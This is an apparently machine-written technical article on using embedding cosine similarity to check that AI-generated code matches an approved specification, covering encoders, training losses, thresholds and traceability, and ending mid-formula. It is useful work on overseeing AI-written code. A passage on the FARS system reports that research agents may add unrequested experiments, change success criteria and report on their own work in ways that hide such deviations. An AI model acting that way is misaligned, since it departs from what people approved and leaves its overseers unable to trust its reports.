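# Embedding cosine similarity as a check that generated code follows an approved specification

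## The check and the problem it is meant to solve

An embedding-similarity check automatically compares a computer program with a written description of what the program should do. A trained model turns each into a list of numbers, both the same length. The check then measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction and reports one figure, at most 1. A high figure is meant to indicate that the code does what the description requires.

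The check is used when a language model writes code from a *specification*, a text in which people state what the code must do and, where it matters, by what method. Someone with the authority to approve the specification does so, and the model then writes the code, often within minutes. Somebody then has to determine whether the code matches what was approved. An unapproved departure from the specification is usually called *drift*.

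Software companies call this spec-driven development. Microsoft's post *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) presents it as a remedy for software that works but misses the original intent. The post attributes this problem to meaning lost at each handoff between stakeholders, designers and programmers. It describes Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit that takes a team through seven steps, starting with general principles and ending with Validate. In that last step, the team verifies that the output matches the specification, but the post largely doesn't specify how.

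A worked case in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) shows what there is to verify. The specification covers a small banking service and has three layers: business rules, a high-level design that names the components, and a low-level design that turns each rule into something a reviewer can check. For example, the rule that no transfer may leave a balance negative becomes an instruction to reject any transfer that exceeds the available balance and write no ledger entry. The full baseline has twenty such clauses. Reviewers approve it before any code exists, and the model generates code from the approved version. Someone then compares the code with the clauses and logs each divergence, and a named person decides whether to fix the code or amend the design. The article's premise is that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to verifying it, which in this process is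 the comparison step.

Automated research has the same problem, except that the code must follow a method description instead of a product specification. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *AI for Auto-Research* that systems can now produce a complete paper for as little as $15, and that production of such papers has far outpaced anyone's ability to verify them. One of the survey's examples is code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm. *SA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing published papers, offers an explanation. A typical coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, so its feedback concerns whether the code executes. This works well for fixing a bug in an existing codebase, where a failing test marks the fault, but it doesn't help when the wrong algorithm runs without errors. *Beyond the Text* (2026) has a separate category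 for this failure, covering modules that exist and run but whose core steps differ from the written description.

Approving a plan does not ensure that an agent will follow it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe a system that wrote 166 research papers with no human intervention while it ran. It converts each accepted proposal into an "experiment contract", a machine-readable list of steps. They warn that an agent given such a plan may still add experiments nobody requested or change the criteria for success, and that these deviations are hard to detect afterwards because the same agent does the work and reports on it. Their system therefore has a separate review agent compare the execution plan with the proposal before each experiment starts. After the run, it relies on the agent that ran the experiment to assess its own work, and on automatic checks that the outputs are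 complete. Deviations are often even harder for outsiders to detect. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### What faithful code has to satisfy

Code is *faithful* if it meets three separate conditions. It must do everything the specification requires, use the required method, and add nothing that changes the result.

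Whether a program behaves correctly depends on its inputs and outputs. If a customer tries to transfer more than the account holds, the bank's program must refuse the transfer and leave the ledger unchanged. Many different programs could do this, and it usually doesn't matter how the programmer implements it.

The method matters when it is part of what the approver agreed to, as is often the case in research code. A statistician who approves one way of handling missing data has a reason for choosing it, but a program that uses another way will still print the right kind of number, in the right place and with the right label.

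Finally, the code must implement every requirement in the specification and add nothing else that affects the result. An extra line that logs progress is harmless, but one that drops outliers before the analysis is drift, even if a good analyst might have suggested it.

People who audit code against a specification tend to record these failures separately. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which covers AI-written changes to software, has a model judge whether a change met each stated intention and, separately, whether it contains modifications outside the request. The rubric in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between wrongly implemented features, missing planned features, and unplanned features. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), on agents that reproduce social-science results, distinguishes contradictions of the method summary from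 omissions. The security firm Trail of Bits also ranks divergences by severity, rating "Spec says X, code does Y" as critical and dangerous undocumented behaviour one level lower. A similarity score combines all of these failures into one number, so a low score doesn't show which demand the code failed to meet.

### A running example

Suppose a hospital research group approves this specification for an analysis program:

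> Exclude participants under 18. Split the data by patient, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Train the classifier over five random seeds. Report macro-F1.

Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that scores each diagnosis separately and then averages the scores, so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. The data is a table with one row per hospital visit, and many patients have several rows. A model returns the following program (leaving out the imports and the routine that builds the classifier):

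```python
df = df[df["age_at_enrolment"] >= 18]
scores = []
for seed in range(5):
    splitter = ShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.2, random_state=seed)
    train_idx, test_idx = next(splitter.split(df))
    train, test = df.iloc[train_idx], df.iloc[test_idx]
    model = build_classifier(seed).fit(train[features], train["diagnosis"])
    predicted = model.predict(test[features])
    scores.append(f1_score(test["diagnosis"], predicted, average="macro"))
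print("macro-F1:", np.mean(scores))
```

The age limit is right, and so are the proportions, the five seeds and the measure. The fault lies in the two lines that make the split. A faithful program would have these in their place:

```python
    splitter = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.2, random_state=seed)
    train_idx, test_idx = next(splitter.split(df, groups=df["patient_id"]))
```

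`GroupShuffleSplit` assigns all of a patient's rows to either the training set or the test set, whereas `ShuffleSplit` assigns each row without regard to patient. With `ShuffleSplit` on a large table, a patient with five visits has about a two-in-three chance of appearing in both sets (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.67), and a patient with ten visits has a chance of nearly nine in ten. The classifier can then learn to recognise particular patients from the training rows and score better on their test rows. The reported macro-F1 will therefore probably overestimate performance on new patients, which is presumably what the group wanted to measure when it asked for a split by patient.

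The program runs without crashing and prints a plausible figure, and the specification contains no expected value to compare it with. The code uses a different method from the specified one, but the only differences in the text are one longer class name and one extra argument. Code that differs from a faithful implementation by a small edit that changes what it does is called a *near-miss*.

### Why a similarity score appeals

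An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model called an encoder produces for a piece of text or code. Encoders are trained to give related inputs vectors that point in similar directions. The *similarity score* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To use the score as a *checkpoint*, a team chooses a *pass mark*, accepts code that scores at or above it, and blocks anything lower or sends it to a person. The checkpoint can produce a *false accept*, where code that departs from the specification passes, or a *false alarm*, where code that follows it fails.

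The check is attractive mostly because the only thing it needs to compare the code with is a description, which a team working from an approved specification already has. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) argues for scoring code against its description alone. It accepts that running unit tests is the gold standard, but notes that writing thorough tests takes a lot of manual work, especially in niche languages such as Verilog and COBOL. Metrics that compare new code with *reference code*, an implementation already known to be right, can't be used for a new task that has none. Asking a large language model for a verdict avoids both problems but is slower and takes more computing.

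Human review takes even more time. In the study that InfoQ reports, reviewers who checked a banking service against its specification took about 48 minutes on average, compared with 27 minutes for those who had only the code and its public interface. Someone has to repeat the review for every new version.

Developers also want checks that give consistent results. In *Introducing tripact*, the developer le0c describes using a coding agent to keep requirements, manuals and tests in agreement. The agent reread everything on every run, which was slow and expensive, and le0c found nothing in the setup suitable for the automated checks that run whenever a programmer submits a change. le0c adds that a model reviewer can catch a discrepancy on one run and miss it on another. A fixed encoder largely avoids this inconsistency because it gives the same two inputs the same score, or very nearly the same.

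The similarity check looks useful for the hospital group. The group has no reference program or expected result to compare the code against, and it will have a test for patients who appear on both sides of the data split only if somebody thinks to write one. The specification is already in the repository, and embedding it and the code would take about a second.

### Documented use as a checkpoint

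As of December 2026, there appears to be no published account of a system that embeds an approved specification, embeds the code written from it, and passes or blocks the work based on the cosine similarity between them, and so no published support for any particular pass mark. This is only weak evidence that the check isn't used, since it takes a few lines of script and a company that runs it internally has little reason to write about it. Most of what can be known about the check therefore comes from related methods.

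The nearest of these is a ranking step. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that generates several candidate programs for a user's request, discards those that do not parse as Python or that raise an error in a sandbox, and returns the remaining program whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the request's. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists embedding similarity between requirements and code among the four main ways of choosing between generated programs. Choosing between programs is easier than deciding whether to accept one, because some candidate always ranks first. The ranking therefore needs no pass mark and cannot reject all the candidates. If a model wrote five programs for the hospital group and all five split by visit, the ranking would still return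 one of them.

Other researchers compute a similarity score between description and code but only report it. Ghoummaid and colleagues trained theirs as a metric for evaluating code generators. *LLM4SFC* (2025) applies that metric to industrial control charts, without requiring that a chart be valid, and gets averages between 0.89 and 0.92 for six proprietary models. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that similarities between code changes and their descriptions cluster between 0.9 and 1.0. Neither study set a pass mark or checked one against faithful and unfaithful code, so these scores can't be treated as passes, even though they are high. The most encouraging result is from a narrow field. *Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking* (2025) reports an encoder, trained on circuits paired with specifications, whose cosines separate circuits that satisfy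 a specification from circuits that violate it.

Some systems act on a score, but they do not compare the specification with the code directly. In *EstRTL*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system for generating hardware description code. A model describes the generated code in words, and the system scores how well the code meets the specification, then releases it, repairs it or starts again. In *Detecting DTC Requirement-Implementation Inconsistencies Using LLMs*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied 89 functions from automotive software and set a cut-off of 0.6. This is a poor precedent for a cosine similarity cut-off because their score is an average of ratings from a language model that compared the requirement with a structured summary of the code, field by field. They used the score only to decide what engineers should look at first. They also regard direct comparison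 of requirements with code as unreliable, because requirements are abstract and code is full of low-level detail.

Tools that can fail a build over drift use other methods. One, written by le0c, counts tags that link each requirement to a test, and le0c acknowledges that a tagged test counts even if it never calls the relevant function. The command-line checker *spec-drift* stops a build when it finds divergences at or above a chosen severity.

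Fixed cut-offs on embedding cosine similarity are fairly common in shipped software, where they compare two texts rather than code with a specification. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined eleven likely cases and confirmed nine, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. LlamaIndex, a widely used library for building applications on language models, accepts an answer as correct at 0.8 by default. LangChain, another such library, treats two documents as duplicates at 0.95. The gate closest in purpose to a specification check is a drift guard that Frias audited in a production system. It checks whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction, and raises an alarm only if the cosine falls below 0.60. A team setting a pass mark for code could borrow any of these numbers, but would have no published reason to prefer one.

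## How a specification and a program are turned into one score

The meaning of a pass mark of 0.8 depends on the encoder, but the computation follows the same steps with any encoder.

### From text to vector

The length of an embedding depends on the encoder, not the input. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the searches that coding agents run over a codebase, includes some encoders that return 896 numbers and others that return 4,096.

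The software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It might cut `GroupShuffleSplit` into `Group`, `Shuffle` and `Split`. The hospital group's specification is perhaps 40 tokens long and the program about 200.

Every encoder has a maximum input length. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives about 32,000 tokens for Alibaba's open models, and Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page gives 8,192. An encoder may also accept much longer inputs than it was trained on. Jina AI's *jina embeddings v2 base code* accepts about 8,000 tokens but was trained on inputs of 512, according to its model card.

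The hospital program easily fits within the embedding model's input limit, but a whole repository usually won't, so the team has to truncate or split it. *Agent Retrieval Bench* cuts off the end of inputs that are too long. Code after the cut can't affect the score, so a program that drops outliers in its last function could get the same score as an otherwise identical program that doesn't.

If the team splits the code into pieces, it needs a rule for combining their scores. *Agent Retrieval Bench* gives each file the score of its best piece. That makes sense for search, because one relevant function is enough reason to open a file. In a check that code follows a specification, the same rule would give a file a high score for one good piece, even if the other pieces were wrong. Averaging counts every piece, but one faulty piece in twenty barely lowers the average.

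The encoder then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so `split` next to `patient_id` ends up with a different vector from `split` in a function that breaks up strings. A step called pooling then reduces the token vectors to one. Some encoders average them, some use the vector of a special token at the start, and some use the last token's vector. Encoders built on language models often use the last token's, because in many such models a token's vector can't draw on later tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues append an end marker to the input and use that marker's vector from the final layer.

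Averaging token vectors can hide a small edit. The faithful and faulty versions of the hospital program differ by about a dozen tokens in 200. Those tokens directly account for about 6% of the average, though they also change the vectors of the tokens around them. Last-token pooling doesn't dilute an edit by a fixed proportion, but it still compresses a program of any length into the same few thousand numbers.

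The encoder processes the specification and the code in separate runs. The computation then compares only the two finished vectors, so it never matches the words "by patient" against the line that makes the split.

Many encoders expect different instructions for the two inputs because their developers built them for search, where a short query has to find a longer document. E5's developers put "query:" or "passage:" before each input when training this widely used family of text encoders. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) explains these prefixes as a way to handle the two roles differently. Jina AI's model card for *jina code embeddings 1.5b* puts "Find the most relevant code snippet given the following query" before the query and "Candidate code snippet" before the code. Qwen3 takes an instruction on the query only. In *EXECRETRIEVAL*,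 Kapoor and Khan (2026) followed each provider's documentation and gave OpenAI's and Mistral's encoders the raw text.

In a specification check, the specification serves as the query and the code as the document. Leaving out the instructions causes no error message. *Agent Retrieval Bench* notes that SentenceTransformers, a common library for running encoders, doesn't add the recommended prompts for some models unless the user asks for them. The documentation for Agno's *gemini embedder* warns that this wrapper applies one task type to every call, so queries and documents are treated the same way. In both cases, the result is a plausible-looking score. Even with the right instructions, the encoder is set up to find relevant code, and the program that splits by visit is highly relevant to the hospital's specification.

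### From two vectors to one number

Let *s* be the embedding of the specification and *c* the embedding of the code. The similarity score is

$$\cos(s,c)=\frac{s\cdot c}{\|s\|\,\|c\|}=\frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the position-by-position products of the two vectors. The denominator is the product of their lengths. Suppose an encoder returned only three numbers for each text, with *s* = (3, 4, 0) for a specification and *c*₁ = (3, 4, 1) and *c*₂ = (4, 3, 1) for two programs. The length of *s* is √(9 + 16) = 5, and both programs have length √26 ≈ 5.099.

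- For *c*₁, the dot product is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25, and the score is 25 / (5 × 5.099) ≈ 0.981.
- For *c*₂, the dot product is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and the score is 24 / (5 × 5.099) ≈ 0.941.

The angles are about 11 and 20 degrees. The vector *c*₂ contains the same three numbers as *c*₁ with the first two swapped, and both would meet a pass mark of 0.9.

Most software first normalises each vector, dividing it by its own length, and then takes the dot product. This gives the same result and discards the lengths, so doubling every number in *c*₁ would leave its score at 0.981. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out that using cosine means assuming that length carries no information relevant to the task. Normalisation is easy to skip by mistake. Agno's documentation says that Google requires users to normalise shortened vectors from one of its older encoders themselves, and that Agno's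 wrapper returns these vectors unchanged. A script that took their plain dot product would not be computing cosine similarity.

Some teams measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between embeddings instead. For normalised vectors this makes no difference to the ranking. Expanding the square gives

$$\|s-c\|^2=\|s\|^2+\|c\|^2-2\,s\cdot c=1+1-2\cos(s,c)=2-2\cos(s,c)$$

because each length is 1 and the dot product is the cosine. In the example, the squared distances come to about 0.039 for *c*₁ and 0.117 for *c*₂. As the cosine goes up the distance must go down, so the two measures rank any set of programs identically, as Bouhsine (2026) shows in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. A pass mark of 0.8 on the cosine is the same test as a maximum distance of √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Without normalisation the equivalence fails: (30, 40, 0) has a cosine of 1 with *s* but lies 45 units away from it, while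 *c*₁ lies 1 unit away.

### What training rewards

The formula works on any two lists of numbers, so whether the result is related to the code's behaviour depends on how the developers trained the encoder.

The usual method is contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a function and the comment that describes it. Jina AI used more than 150 million pairs of this kind, along with coding questions and their answers. Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs and adjusts the encoder so that every description moves closer to its own code and further from the other code in the batch. The quantity that training tries to reduce is usually a version of the InfoNCE loss, which *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for C and C++ code search, states for description *i* in a form equivalent to

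$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(s_i,c_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\cos(s_i,c_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the embedding of the *i*-th description, *c*ᵢ is the embedding of the matching code, and *c*ⱼ runs over the embeddings of all *N* pieces of code in the batch, including the matching one. The exponential function exp makes every term positive, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature τ is a small positive number that the developers choose, and lowering it increases the effect of a given gap between two cosines. The fraction is the matching code's share of the total, and the loss is 0 when that share is 1.

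In the worked example, the cosines of *c*₁ and *c*₂ differ by 0.039. If *c*₁ is the right code, *c*₂ is the only other candidate, and the temperature is 0.05, the value used in *CLARC*, then the right code gets a share of 0.69 and the loss is 0.38. If *c*₂ were instead unrelated code with a cosine of 0.1, its share would be about two in a hundred million and the loss would be practically zero.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) show in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that the loss acts on each rejected example in proportion to that example's share of the softmax total. Off-topic code therefore has almost no effect on the encoder's training once it is far enough away. Code that narrowly misses the specification would still produce a strong correction, but only if the batch contained some.

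A batch of randomly chosen pairs will almost never contain a nearly right program for the same specification. The hospital's specification would appear alongside descriptions of date parsers and sorting routines, so the encoder could match it to the right program from mentions of a classifier, random seeds and macro-F1, without distinguishing a split by patient from a split by visit. If the rejected examples are mostly about other topics, training does little to teach the encoder to tell right code from nearly right code.

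Developers of code encoders know that the wrong examples in random training batches are too easy to tell from the right answer. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes several open code encoders trained with hard negatives, which are wrong examples chosen because they resemble the right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues add a set of them for each query. How much this helps a specification check depends on how close the hard negatives are to the right answer. Those found by searching existing code will often be other functions on the same subject, which differ from the approved program much more than a copy with one argument missing does.

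The Qwen3 loss also leaves out other candidates in the batch that score more than 0.1 above the right answer, because they may be correct answers that nobody labelled. That is sensible with search data, but it would also leave out near-misses that score that high, and those are the errors the encoder most needs to be trained on.

Robinson and colleagues also prove a more general result for an idealised setting with unlimited rejected examples and evenly distributed features. In that setting, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it separates inputs by a given feature or ignores that feature. Their experiments used images. Across 33 encoders trained on pictures of coloured, textured shapes, lower loss went with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Harder training examples reduced errors on shape and texture but increased errors on colour. Code may behave differently,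 but given the proof, it is not safe to assume that a well-trained encoder has recorded every detail that matters.

Kapoor and Khan found that ordinary encoders often scored wrong programs higher than right ones. Some researchers instead train encoders on labels for correctness, which changes what the training rewards.

### Why the number has no fixed meaning

Training does not fix the absolute level of the scores, because the loss depends only on the gaps between them. If every cosine in a batch rose by the same amount, the numerator and denominator of the loss would grow by the same factor, leaving the loss unchanged. The loss is the same whether the right code scores 0.9 and the wrong code 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.4. The temperature determines how large the gaps need to be. At a temperature of 0.05, a gap of 0.1 gives the right code about 7 times the weight of the wrong code, and at 0.01 about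 22,000 times. An encoder trained at the lower temperature can reach a low loss while keeping nearly all its scores in a narrow band.

Embeddings also tend to point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the word vectors inside three language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, occupied a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words was close to 1.

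Encoders trained for comparison differ widely in the cosine similarity they give unrelated texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the average cosine between random pairs of short texts for nineteen models. The average was 0.996 for GPT-2, 0.696 for E5-large, 0.308 for BGE-large and 0.016 for all-mpnet-base. If E5-large's vectors were spread evenly in all directions, nearly all unrelated pairs would score between -0.1 and 0.1.

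A high average similarity doesn't by itself harm the ranking. Parupudi found that the harm came from variation concentrated in a few directions, as in GPT-2, where a single coordinate held 41% of it. E5-large doesn't have this problem, and no other simple measure ranked pairs noticeably better than cosine on encoders like it.

The average cosine also depends on the input format. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), one encoder gave invoice texts an average cosine of 0.496 when every text had the same field labels, and 0.282 and 0.365 in two other formats.

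*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) shows how this affects a fixed threshold. The test used 1,379 pairs of English sentences that people had already rated for similarity, with 24.5% rated 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% |
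| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% |

The six encoders rank the pairs about equally well. But a cosine near 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A team that changed its encoder but kept its pass mark could go from rejecting most code to accepting most of it.

These were English sentences, but code encoders also give different scores to the same pairs. In *DivAlgo* (2026), a study of how varied the algorithms in generated programs are, the average similarity for one category of code pairs is 0.89 with CodeXEmbed and 0.78 with Jina AI's older code encoder. The model card for Jina AI's newer code encoder includes a small example with two requests. A correct Python program for printing "Hello World!" scores 0.767 against its request, and a correct C++ array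 of five zeros scores 0.661, while the mismatched pairs score about 0.1. The encoder separates the correct pairs from the mismatched ones in this example, but a pass mark of 0.8 would reject both correct programs.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves that cosines between embeddings can be arbitrary in a class of linear models used in recommender systems. These models give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest in the item from their dot product. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Now multiply the user's second number by 10 and divide each item's second number by 10. The user becomes (2, 10) and the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between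 the items is now 0.98. A training objective that depends only on the predictions has the same value for both versions.

The proof covers linear models whose objective penalises only the product of the user and item matrices. When the objective penalises each matrix separately, Steck and colleagues show that the cosines are unique. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but don't prove it. One of their remedies is to train the model on cosine similarity, which contrastive training with the loss above already does.

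Bouhsine's reply mainly argues that normalising during training removes the freedom to rescale, while normalising afterwards does not. The proof in the reply has a gap. After the two items in the example are scaled to length 1, stretching them along one axis and shrinking them along the other can still change their cosine from 0 to 0.5 while both keep length 1. That freedom normally disappears when there are many items pointing in varied directions, so the conclusion holds in practice for the models Bouhsine discusses.

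Steck and colleagues' result is therefore a poor reason to reject a similarity check built on a standard contrastive encoder. It is more of a warning against taking vectors straight from a general language model, which isn't trained to produce vectors for cosine comparison. In Parupudi's study, most models of that kind also produced vectors that varied mainly along a few directions, and for those models cosine ranked pairs worse than simple alternatives did.

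## What is compared with what

The most obvious inputs to a similarity score are the specification and the program. A team can also split both into pieces, compare the specification with a model's description of the code, compare the code with a program it already trusts, or train an encoder for the task. The choice affects which errors can change the score and how much the team has to prepare.

| Comparison | What comes out | What it needs besides the specification and the code |
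|---|---|---|
| Whole specification with whole program | One score | An off-the-shelf encoder |
| Each requirement with each function | A score for every pair | An encoder and a way to split both texts |
| Specification with a description of the code | One score and a readable description | An encoder and a language model |
| New code with reference code | One score | An encoder and a program known to be right |
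| Specification with program, using a specially trained encoder | One score | Many programs labelled right or wrong |

### The whole specification against the whole program

In the simplest version, the hospital group would embed its four sentences and the script with a pretrained encoder and get one cosine similarity score. The example on Jina AI's model card suggests that this score can be used to detect a program about the wrong subject. There is much less reason to trust it to identify the faithful program out of two on the same subject, since Kapoor and Khan found that ordinary encoders often score the wrong one higher.

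*Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking* includes a test of CodeBERT, an off-the-shelf encoder from 2020 trained on code and its comments. The test uses a more exact kind of specification, logic formulas, and the programs are circuits written out as text. For each formula, CodeBERT ranked 100 circuits, only one of which satisfied it. The right circuit's average rank was 41, compared with 50.5 expected from a random order, and it never came first in 99 searches. With 1,000 circuits, its average rank was 540, slightly worse than random.

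This is a harsh test for CodeBERT, because its training data probably included very little text like these formulas and circuits, and its developers didn't train it to produce vectors for cosine comparison. A current code-search encoder would probably do better on an English specification and a Python script. But the result shows that general training on code is not enough for an encoder to detect whether a program meets a specification.

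### Each requirement against each function

A team can instead split the specification into *m* requirements and the program into *n* functions, embed each piece, and compute all *m* × *n* cosines. If a requirement has no high score with any function, the code may have left it out. A function with no high score may be something the model added that nobody asked for. This takes little extra computation, because the encoder runs only *m* + *n* times and cosines are quick to compute.

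The method comes from traceability link recovery, the task of finding which parts of a codebase implement which requirements. Antoniol and colleagues, and then Marcus and Maletic, used cosine similarity for this in the early 2000s. They built their vectors from word counts, so a requirement and a file scored high if they used the same words or, in Marcus and Maletic's version, words that tend to occur together. Current systems mostly use neural encoders, as *R2Code* (2026) describes. Most work compares requirements with whole files, but *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) describes one system, FTLR, that matches single sentences to single methods.

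The clearest recent figures for cosine similarity alone come from Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*. They took three Java projects whose true links between requirements and files were known, embedded every requirement and file with an OpenAI encoder, and kept the 20 highest-scoring files for each requirement. In the table below, recall is the share of true links the procedure found, and precision is the share of its proposed links that were true. The precision figures, the chance level and the ceiling are calculated from the counts they report.

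| Project | Requirements and files | Recall | Recall by chance | Precision | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour (tourism) | 58 and 116 | 80.5% | 17% | 21.4% | 27% |
| iTrust (health care) | 131 and 226 | 53.1% | 9% | 5.8% | 11% |
| Dronology (drones) | 57 and 184 | 44.8% | 11% | 15.4% | 34% |

Precision is low partly because keeping 20 files per requirement brings in many wrong ones when a requirement in these projects has only two to seven true links on average. Recall is far above chance in all three projects, so the cosine carries information about which code belongs to which requirement, but it misses about half the links in two of them.

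Many of the missed links could be found. When Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the code at once and told it to prefer false links to missed ones, it found 80.9% of the links on average, compared with 59.5% for the cosine ranking, but fewer than one in five of the links it proposed were correct. They found that retrieval by similarity works best when a requirement uses the same vocabulary as the code. For example, six files implement an eTour use case in which a tourist leaves feedback on a site, but existing systems that start from a similarity search find only the two whose wording is close to the use case.

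*Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a text-similarity method on 99 projects of several kinds. The method's average F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.38 for linking requirements to code and 0.56 for linking tests to the code they test. The best earlier method for linking requirements to code, a neural network that also uses the structure of the project, reaches about 0.70. Zou and colleagues attribute the text-similarity method's weak performance to the difference between ordinary language and code, which contains many calls unrelated to the wording of a requirement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method averaged only 0.35 when linking requirements to other requirements, where both sides are ordinary language.

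These figures don't directly measure how well a specification check would work. In one respect they are too pessimistic, since a check for missing requirements has to find only one function for each requirement, not every link. The bigger problem is that a true link means only that the code is meant to implement the requirement, not that it does so correctly. Suppose the hospital program had a function called `split_data` that split the data by visit. A good traceability system should still link it to "Split the data by patient", because that is the requirement it was written for. The link would be correct, but counting it as evidence that the code follows the specification would be a false accept.

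Comparing pieces is therefore better for finding omissions than errors. If the model had left out the age limit, probably no function would have matched "Exclude participants under 18" very well. The comparison is harder with the hospital script because it has no functions. The group would have to cut it into single statements or small blocks, and a line such as `train, test = df.iloc[train_idx], df.iloc[test_idx]` gives an encoder very little information.

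### The specification against a description of the code

In *back-translation*, a language model describes in English what the code does. The check then compares that description with the specification, so the encoder receives two English texts instead of English and Python.

Ponnusamy (2025), in *Bridging LLM-Generated Code and Requirements*, built a score on this idea. A model writes code for a requirement, and the same model then reads the code and reconstructs the requirement. The SBC score compares the original with the reconstruction:

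$$\text{SBC}=0.7\,S+0.1\,B+0.2\,C$$

*S* is the cosine between the embeddings of the two texts. *B* is BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences they share. *C*, for completeness, starts from the important words in each text, mainly nouns and verbs, and subtracts a penalty for those that are missing from the reconstruction or extra in it:

$$C=1-\frac{\text{missing}+\text{extra}}{\text{all distinct keywords}}$$

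The missing and extra keywords are all the keywords the texts don't share, so *C* is the fraction of all keywords that the texts share.

One of Ponnusamy's examples is a requirement for a program that returns the area of a circle. The reconstruction got a cosine of 0.7811, a BLEU of 0.1241 and a completeness of 0.3, for a weighted total of 0.547 + 0.012 + 0.060 = 0.619. The missing words included "formula" and "r²", and the extra ones included "json" and "endpoint". A developer can act on this list more easily than on the score, but it doesn't show whether the code lacked the formula or the model's description just omitted it.

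The experiment ran four open models, with 7 to 22 billion parameters, three times each on 90 new requirements covering user interfaces, databases and business logic. Ponnusamy reports that reconstructions scoring above 0.55 were easy to interpret, and that those above 0.65 were very close to the original in meaning. These are judgements about the descriptions. The study didn't run the code against tests or ask people to rate it, so there is no evidence that code scoring above 0.65 is more often right than code scoring below it. The weights are also a judgement and were not fitted to any measure of correctness. The four models' scores rose and fell together across requirements, perhaps because some requirements are harder to implement, or because some are easier to restate in similar words.

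The describing model can also leave a defect out of its description. A model asked for a requirement will tend to write what requirements usually contain, and it may describe what the code was evidently meant to do. For the faulty hospital program, it could easily write "split the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing", which is true but omits the one detail that is wrong. It might write the same sentence for the faithful program, giving both programs the same score on this point. Using the same model to write and describe the code, as Ponnusamy did, probably adds to the risk, because a model that misunderstood the requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in its description.

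Even an accurate description may not lower the score much. Suppose the reconstruction matched the hospital specification except for having "visit" in place of "patient". The specification has about twelve keywords, so the two texts would share eleven of thirteen distinct keywords. *C* would fall from 1 to 0.85, which would lower the SBC score by 0.03. The cosine and BLEU would fall too, but two texts that differ in one word usually have very similar embeddings. The word lists would be more useful because they would show "patient" as missing and "visit" as extra. Some systems give the description to a model judge at this stage instead of using the cosine.

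### New code against reference code

A team that already has a correct implementation can compare new code with it. Teams often have one when they translate a program to another framework or benchmark a code generator against known solutions. The hospital group has no correct implementation, and it might not need a new program if it did.

The best-known metric of this kind is CodeBERTScore, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It doesn't reduce each program to one vector. It keeps a vector for every token, finds the closest partner for each token in the other program, and averages the results. If the reference code has token vectors *r*ᵢ and the new code has token vectors *c*ⱼ, then

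$$P=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j}\max_i\,\cos(r_i,c_j)\qquad R=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_j\,\cos(r_i,c_j)$$

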